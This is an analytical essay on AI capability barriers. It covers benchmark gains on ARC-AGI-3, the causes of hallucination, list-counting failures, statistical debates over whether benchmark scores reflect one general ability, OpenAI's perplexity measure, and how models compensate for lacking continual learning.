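Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the standard setup, nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's result, and ARC Prize thinks stronger logical reasoning explains the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives another possible reason. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format had become public, so it could have paid people to label examples from similar puzzles and then rewarded the model for exploring them well. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

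Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to this explanation. On these games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it statistically tied with two other models. In a game built around common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this genre, though his test can't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 this way.

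The gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from narrow practice, in which case the solution was specific to that benchmark, or from general improvements in reasoning, which should remove other barriers too. Faisal reports that ARC Prize takes the second view, because it believes that recent AI proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, depend on the same skills of setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The proofs and the success on the games came within the same few months, but companies were also paying for practice in maths and long tasks at the time, so the timing fits both explanations.

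ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra writes down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and plans with a shorthand it makes up. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) counts this as a symbolic world model, something he has wanted for nearly a decade, and sees it as confirming his position. He also admits that outsiders don't know how robust the skill is or how the system works. If Astra learned the shorthand during ordinary training, the case supports his claim that AI needs symbols, but not his claim that people have to build them in.

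ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal writes that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which is close to the weakness on open-ended work that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

### Hallucination

Hallucination has been harder to remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a good explanation, tracing the problem to two stages of a model's development.

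The first is pretraining, where a model has to memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, and a larger network trained on the same text can't learn those.

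Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI illustrated the result with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
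| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini ranks first. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while every other test rewarded guessing.

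Human-feedback training had already helped. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily guess less on the rest. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the company's factual questions correctly, the best score at the time. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, the same rate as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

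Models can still hallucinate when they have access to documents. Marcus complained in early 2025 that Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web before it writes, had apparently made up many of the numbers in a paper on tariffs. New methods have reduced hallucination a good deal but haven't eliminated it. If Kalai and colleagues are right, much of what remains is due to what developers choose to reward.

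### One visible failure, several forms

In late 2024, critics cited in Second Thoughts pointed to models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Miscounting looks like a single weakness, and people usually attribute it to how text enters the network, either because tokens break up words or because the model loses track of long inputs. If either explanation is right, different models should make similar mistakes.

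Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven openly available chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for only the number of items. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%, and the models made different mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen tended to give a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen counted every list of ten words correctly but only one in twenty lists of eleven, usually answering 12. When Meta's Llama was wrong, it nearly always counted too low. OLMo, a fully open model, often gave one of the same few mid-range numbers.

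Splitting words into several tokens didn't cause the counting errors, because every model counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, even though the strings take about four times as many tokens. Within the Qwen family, accuracy rose with size, from 58% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 32 billion and 86% at 72 billion. But Llama, with 70 billion parameters, reached 43%, less than the smallest Qwen.

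Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the count from the network's internal numbers. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still recovered the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. So the models had usually encoded the right count but failed to output it.

Even models that made the same mistake needed different repairs. Reversing and halving the output of one late part of the network fixed 20% to 25% of the failures on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Google's Gemma, even though Gemma also tended to turn odd numbers into even ones. In Qwen, the change also broke more answers than it fixed. Instruction training widened the gap between even and odd lengths in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 47 points in the pretrained version to 77.

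Yet telling Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, the three models tested, to write out the items before giving the total raised accuracy to between 97% and 100%. These models are well behind the frontier, and the task is tiny, but the result shows why lists of barriers need careful reading. An entry such as "can't count" may cover several different faults, and one fix can remove them all, so the fact that a fix works across models doesn't prove that their faults have the same cause.

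| Barrier | Fell to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Method | InstructGPT beat a model 135 times its size; the barrier has partly returned in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Multi-step maths | Both | Written-out working helped only the larger PaLM models, and reasoning training did more for a large model |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Method | Pretraining gained about 10 points in five years; o3 gained far more |
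| ARC-AGI-2 | Method, with the share of size unknown | An offline system scored 91%, but frontier developers don't publish model sizes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Method, with the share of size unknown | Keeping the model's reasoning added 30 points or more |
| Counting items in a list | Method | Writing the items out first worked in all three models tested |
| Hallucination | Still standing | Human feedback and training to decline have reduced it |

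## Whether benchmark scores point to one underlying ability

Studying barriers one at a time gives mixed answers, partly because developers usually change model size, data and method together. Some researchers have instead looked at many benchmarks at once. A model's rank in maths should be a good guide to its rank in law and coding if one underlying ability governs how well it does at everything, and a poor guide if the abilities are separate.

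Psychologists have been asking the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence, contributes to performance on all the tests. Researchers now apply methods that grew out of his work to AI models' benchmark scores.

### How researchers look for a general factor

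The correlation between two tests ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if scores on the two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 if high scores on one tend to go with neither high nor low scores on the other. A rank correlation uses the models' positions in each ranking instead of their scores.

Twelve tests have 66 pairwise correlations, which is a lot to take in. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them in four steps:

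1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the average.) Twelve tests then have a total variance of 12.
3. Combine each model's scores into one number, using a weight for each test. Choose the weights that make this number vary as much as possible between models, while keeping the sum of their squares at 1.
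4. Divide the variance of the combined number by the total. The result is the share of all the differences between models that one number can capture.

The combined number is the first component. The second is the best combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, collected scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 versions of leading models as of July 2026. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair had correlated at exactly that level, the first principal component would have explained 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79.4%. A large first component therefore mostly reflects how strongly the benchmarks correlate, and it doesn't show why they do.

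Test scores can also correlate by chance. To allow for this, researchers run PCA on tables of random numbers with the same shape as the real one, and keep only the components with more variance than random numbers would usually produce. For a table the size of Zhu's, the thresholds are 1.79 for the first component and 1.57 for the second. The real components had variances of 9.53 and 0.91, so only the first met its threshold.

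Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that each score is a mixture of a few hidden factors, plus something peculiar to that test, such as noise. A general factor is one that raises the scores on all the tests. Some researchers report its share of the total variance, and others report its share of only the variance that the tests have in common, so percentages from different studies aren't always comparable.

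### How strongly the tests agree

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard on twelve tests of reasoning, maths, reading and knowledge. All correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people who take a wide range of mental tests. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

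The comparison with people is a little unfair. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and none involved pictures or spatial reasoning. Most were also much longer than tests for people, which reduces noise. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. But a general factor alone didn't fit the data well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

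The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29% (0.54²) of the variance in models' scores on it. The rest must come from something else, such as the quality of the data or the training method. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, hardly changed between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly.

Later studies have found similar levels of agreement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across about 15 benchmarks. The correlation was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

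Some studies find more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found several across 29 models and 27 tasks. Zhu counts three in their results and cites another team that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu thinks the number depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data.

### Two worlds with the same scores

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on scores from the 39 benchmarks in Epoch's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, with positive and fairly even weights across the benchmarks. This share may be lower than in other studies because the benchmarks are more varied and Burnham had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

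Burnham imagines two worlds that could produce this result. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, and every score goes up.

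The deep world is a strong version of the view that barriers have a common cause, and the contingent world is a strong version of the view that each barrier needs its own solution. Burnham points out that benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either world.

A small example shows why. Suppose that developers work on maths and law separately, and that both scores rise steadily over the years:

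maths score = time trend + noise
law score = time trend + other noise

Suppose scores on a maths test and a law test both follow a trend in which later models do better, and this trend has a variance of 9 across the models in the sample. Each test also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 10, of which 9 is shared, so the tests correlate at 9/10 = 0.9 and the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance. The tests correlate only because later models are better at both. If a researcher subtracts the trend from each score, only the noise is left, so the correlation falls to 0 and the first component accounts for 50% of the variance, the least possible with two tests.

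Trying to tell the worlds apart by removing the effect of release date can mislead in both directions. In a deep world where the one general ability improves steadily with time, that ability is the trend, so subtracting the trend removes it and the correlation again falls to 0.

Some agreement can also survive in a contingent world. Suppose release date accounts for only 6 of the 9 units of shared variance, and the other 3 come from developers' budgets, because rich companies spend more on both maths and law. The correlation starts at 0.9 as before and falls to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 after a researcher removes the effect of date, although there is still no general ability. A deep world in which some developers' models have more general ability than others of the same date would give the same two correlations.

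### What is left after removing size or date

Three studies have made adjustments of this kind, one for model size and two for release date.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen because early models did worse on it than the average person. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the score. This lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, subtracted a straight-line trend in release date from five benchmarks, which lowered the average correlation among 19 models from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu did the same with twelve benchmarks and then repeated the factor analysis.

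| Study | Models | Adjusted for | Share of the first component or factor, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Number of parameters | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Zhu's percentages are shares of the variance that the tests have in common, while the other two are shares of all the variance. The drops are similar, at 12 to 15 points, and most of the agreement remains in each study. But Zhu's drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the drop was 24 points.

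These results rule out the simplest contingent explanation, that benchmark scores correlate only because later models are better at everything. The scores could still correlate because some developers have more money, data or staff than others and use them to improve every ability.

Kearns goes further and argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and a curve based on size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores, which flatten out near the guessing rate and near full marks. With these changes, the dominant factor split into three main ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

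But Kearns also tried rescaling the scores without adding size, and got 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Similar rescaling had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 92%. The number of factors is therefore hard to treat as a fact about the models, because a researcher can change it by choosing a different scale.

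All three of Kearns's factors rise with model size. As models grow, they improve first at tasks such as counting objects and later at understanding sarcasm and everyday causes, while keeping track of shuffled objects over several steps is mostly limited to the largest models. This is roughly what the quanta model predicts. Scale can produce several distinct abilities, just as glasses improve a short-sighted pupil's reading and arithmetic without making them the same skill. If so, a developer would still see everything improve together, though for a different reason than in Burnham's deep world.

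### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by period and ran PCA on scores from four older benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder maths problems) and HumanEval (coding).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
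| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the rise to every laboratory then following the same recipe of larger networks and more text. The fall came as laboratories specialised, and then as reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 arrived. In the last period, the second component seemed to separate benchmarks that reward long reasoning from those that reward broad recall.

If he is right, the scaling era looked like the deep world, and new training methods have since made abilities more separate. However, the last period has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. A second component did not pass in any of the periods or larger samples that he could test.

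The difference between Krakauer's 92% and 64% may also arise because the correlation between two tests depends on how widely the models in the sample differ. In the example of the time trend, the shared variance was 9 because the models spanned several years. Four strong models from the same period, all close to full marks on old benchmarks, differ much less. If their shared variance is 1 and the noise is still 1, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With four tests, that lowers the first component from 92.5% to 62.5%, which is close to Krakauer's figures, although the only change is that the models are closer together in ability. Krakauer warns that a benchmark stops distinguishing models as they approach its maximum score. Epoch similarly warns that benchmarks covering a short range of release dates may disagree about which models are best.

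Krakauer also subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks and looked at the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes the negative correlations as evidence that models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another. But subtracting the first component produces negative correlations by itself. When the weights are equal, as they nearly are here, each model's leftover scores add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With K tests, the leftover scores then have an average correlation of about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

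The benchmark pairs that stayed positively correlated are better evidence of separate abilities. MATH and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may therefore be partly distinct skills, though 19 models is a small sample.

The study's best evidence for a general factor comes from the seven models released between April and September 2024. The first component accounted for 77% of the variance in their scores on the five benchmarks. A time trend can't explain much of this, because the models came out within six months of one another.

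### Signs of more than one ability

A second factor may help to predict scores even if it is too weak to pass a statistical test. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either each model's average score on those eleven or three factors. Zhu was most interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks. On these four, the average explained 77% of the differences between models, and the three factors explained 81%.

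The advantage was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, and three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The advantage held for methods that add up weighted scores, which made the best predictions. The single average did better with methods that use decision trees, but those methods predicted these four benchmarks less accurately. So a single number summarizes a model very well, though it leaves out some information.

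The weights of the second component in Epoch's data gave Burnham a hint of what it might measure. They were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest maths. A colleague who saw them told him, "it's Claude". Five Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, scored highest on the component, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

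Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths without further investment. In the deep world, work on coding should have improved their maths too. But the component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, and outsiders don't know how much effort Anthropic spent on maths. Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on practice environments is stronger evidence, though not conclusive. The scores are about a year old, so the pattern may not have lasted.

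Burnham suggested checking whether a benchmark unlike anything in the training data still correlates with the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and ran ten models on versions in words and in pictures. In Raven's matrices, the player completes a grid of patterns. In the second test, the player searches boxes for tokens without needlessly reopening any. The third is a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning.

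The models' average on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which supports the deep world. The exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, which correlated at only 0.09, though with ten models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, but only six models had taken both.

Still, both studies suggest that if any ability is partly independent of the rest, vision is a good candidate. Models did worse on picture versions of all three psychological tests than on versions in words, whereas people found Raven's matrices easier in pictures. Vision is also on the opposite side of Burnham's second component from Claude's strengths.

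### Agreement without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation of Spearman's correlations, in which tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent small abilities, all counting equally, and each test draws on a random 730 of them. Any two tests then share about 533, since 73% of 730 is 533, and they correlate at 533/730 = 0.73 even though none of the abilities is general. Epoch found the same correlation for AI models, as did Ilić and Gignac.

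Psychologists still disagree about whether a single capacity causes scores on different tests to correlate. Krakauer distinguishes that claim from the statistical fact that the scores correlate, which both sides accept. Some psychologists add that abilities may help each other develop, which would also make them correlate.

Thomson's explanation is at least as plausible for language models as for people. Whatever the subject, most benchmarks require a model to understand written English, keep track of what the question asked and answer in the right format. A model that gets better at these skills will improve on all of those benchmarks. Thomson's explanation describes a world between Burnham's two, in which work on one test helps with another in proportion to how much the tests overlap.

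AI benchmark scores can also agree for reasons that don't apply to people's test scores. Developers train their models on much the same web text, so models may learn the same things in similar proportions. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and can work on all of them at once. Burnham mentions that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. This may distort the sample of tests available to researchers.

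### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 for a single measurement that could stand in for all benchmarks. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

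Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss that scaling laws describe. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

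| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in maths |

Pachocki thinks that training a model to predict text creates its intelligence, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning mainly bring out what is already there. In effect, he believes that prediction is the underlying ability. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more abilities to appear between levels 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

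In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the data but sees a serious problem in it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, but GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was far more capable, as its lead over even o3 on ARC-AGI-2 showed. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Perplexity has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, which may be why the measure now looks so good.

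Pachocki could reply that GPT-4 already had the necessary abilities and that OpenAI needed almost three years to bring them out. If so, his theory would survive, but the measure would be less useful, because a laboratory could stay below the agreed limit and still make its models far more capable.

Comparing laboratories is also difficult, because each cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The loss per token is 1.0 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so the second looks much worse. Measuring the loss per character would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help with differences in training data, because a company that trains on a lot of code will do better on a test made of code. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve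 is an artefact of how it took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could stay within a limit measured on code by leaving some kinds of code out of pretraining and teaching them later. Kaplan also thinks that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't cover.

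The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 strongly supports Kaplan's side, at least on whether perplexity is a complete measure. A model's scores on many benchmarks can rise a lot while its prediction of text hardly improves, so the general factor can't be only the quality of pretraining. It might be a single ability that reinforcement learning also raises, or a collection of abilities that OpenAI improved one at a time.

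### Experiments that would separate the two worlds

Public benchmark scores can't settle whether there is one underlying ability, because developers choose what to work on and outsiders see only the results. To find out, researchers would have to change one ability on purpose and measure the effect on the others, which is easier to do with models than with people.

A developer could make four copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different subject, such as maths, coding, law or picture puzzles, and test every copy on all four. Suppose the tests have comparable scales and training in maths raises a copy's maths score by 10 points. Its law score should then rise by about 10 points in the deep world and not at all in the contingent world. If Thomson is right and each test shares 73% of its small abilities with any other, the law score should rise by about 7. Developers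 must already have some of this information from their own training, but they haven't published it in a form that would answer the question.

Outsiders could improve on Burnham's test with an unusual benchmark by using fully open models such as OLMo, whose makers publish the training text. Burnham notes that nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for their models, because the training data are secret. With open models, researchers could search the training text, build a benchmark unlike anything in it and compare models released at about the same time. They would need many more than ten models. A high correlation with the models' other scores would support the deep world or Thomson's, and a correlation near zero would support the contingent one.

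Another approach is to predict scores on whole groups of tests that the researcher hasn't used. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, so a prediction for one of the four benchmarks that simulate paid work could still be based on the other three. Hiding all four at once would be a harder test. A researcher could go further by publishing predictions for benchmarks that don't exist yet. If a single index predicts those scores as well as it predicts today's, it probably measures something deeper than what developers happen to be working on.

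## How one ability can make up for the lack of another

Whether or not a single ability underlies benchmark scores, an AI system may not need every ability that people have. A pupil who never learned her times tables can still work out 7 × 8 by starting with 8 and adding 8 six more times. She gets the right answer a little slowly, and a teacher who sees only her answers won't notice the gap. For 286 × 347, the same method takes 285 additions, and she will probably make a mistake or run out of time.

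AI developers rely on similar substitutions. They use long inputs and written notes in place of continual learning, inference compute in place of training, and repeated attempts in place of reliability. How far a substitution helps depends on how much of the strength is needed to replace a given amount of what is missing, and on the point beyond which more of the strength adds nothing. Replacing scarce chips with more researchers is different because it concerns how companies build AI, not what a finished system can do.

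### The argument over learning on the job

A language model's weights, the parameters that store its knowledge, stay fixed once its developer releases it. Whatever the model picks up from a user stays in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and is lost when the session ends. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge because the network stores all of it in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a popular workaround called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top. It works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

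Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) treats models' inability to learn on the job as the main reason to expect a longer wait for AGI. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs such as picking good clips from a transcript. He still hired people, because people get better. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played either. He argued that no instructions would be good enough to teach someone this way.

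Patel agreed that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions were good. But it lost that understanding when the session ended, and he doubted that a written summary could preserve it. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

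In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argued that broad training and long inputs may be enough without learning on the job. He said that training gives models far broader knowledge than any employee has, and that a million-token context holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. His example was programming, where a new employee might take six months to understand a codebase that a model can read directly. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is already a written record of what a programmer has to know. Amodei answered that, in programming, everything a person would learn on the job fits into the context window.

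They therefore disagree mostly about how much of other jobs anyone could write down. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's essay, Mowshowitz added that people would reorganise work around what models can do rather than give up because models don't fit jobs designed for humans.

### How much experience fits in a context window

Epoch AI has estimated how many tokens it would take to keep a record of work in context. An agent that recorded its computer work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would use 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens would last about half an hour. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch supposes that an office worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000, and rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day.

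| Length of input | Work it holds as screenshots | Work it holds as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 1 billion tokens | 556 hours | 27 years |

An eight-hour workday takes 100,000 tokens as text and 14.4 million as screenshots, 144 times as many. Six months of workdays would take about 12.5 million tokens as text or 1.8 billion as screenshots. Amodei's case is therefore much stronger for jobs done in words than for jobs like video editing, where the worker has to see and hear the material.

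Even 12.5 million tokens is more than current models accept. Epoch reported that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year, but the trend hasn't continued. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take 2 million tokens in 2024, and most of the leading models Epoch tested in 2026 take about a million. Amodei told Patel that longer windows are an engineering problem and need no new research. A model stores intermediate numbers for every token it has read, and its chips have to keep all of these numbers in memory they can read quickly. Amodei also said that a model can get worse on long inputs if its developer trained it only on shorter ones.

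Cost is another limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, reading six months of work once would cost $125 as text or $18,000 as screenshots. An agent also has to consult its context again each time it acts, though OpenAI has separate rates for text that its system has recently processed. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind decided not to release a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the expense.

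Models are getting better at finding things in long inputs. One of OpenAI's tests hides several near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. In conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. But using everything in the context window well is harder than finding a passage. Epoch ran several models on a board game and had the software summarise the session either at 250,000 tokens or when the window was about 90% full. Claude Fable 5 did 12 points better with the longer context, while GPT-5.5 did 13 points worse.

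### Learning by taking notes

The board game comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026), which tests whether models improve with practice. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. An agent plays its opening segment ten times, and its score is the better of the last two games, out of 21 objectives. The agent can carry specific lessons past each summary only by writing notes. To separate learning from general skill, Epoch also ran agents that played just two games, both of which counted, and subtracted their score from that of the ten-game agents.

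In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of learning. Scores stayed flat over 30 games, and the gain from extra practice was zero or negative. An outside auditor found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch had refused to force the agents to reorganise their notes, so the gain probably came from better models. If so, growing general ability is making note-taking a better substitute for built-in learning, as someone who expects scale to overcome most barriers would predict.

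Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested a wider range of work, including forecasting disease outbreaks, playing poker and querying a database with deliberately confusing names. Each system worked through a series of related problems, once with its memory of earlier ones and once without. They measured learning as

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

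A system that earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because memory added 0.2 of the 0.8 the system was missing. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, reached 25.4%, and the same model with a notepad reached 18.2%. A more elaborate system, which used GPT-5.4 and kept a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost twice as much to run as the best system. These models are several versions old, but the ranking supports Patel's worry that summaries lose something.

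Old lessons can also do harm. Halfway through the database task, somebody renames the tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the agent learned is now wrong. Agents tended to hold on to early beliefs even when feedback showed they were wrong. Employees make this mistake too, but a stored note has no date unless the system records one.

Notes work better when the system learns whether each attempt succeeded. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights kept an external memory that it updated with verdicts and corrections. The comparison system used retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, but its store never changed. The learning agent succeeded 2.6 times as often with Mistral Large, and solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. OpenAI has also changed its coding tool, Codex, in a way that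 addresses one of Patel's complaints. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows, so it can still find the reason for a decision if the notes omit it.

### Updating the weights

Other researchers want to remove the barrier instead of working around it. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model. While the model runs, the memory network updates its weights whenever the input is surprising, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, makes some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly, so that the fast parts can take in new information while the slow parts preserve what the model has already learned.

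HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard networks on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it is trying to solve.

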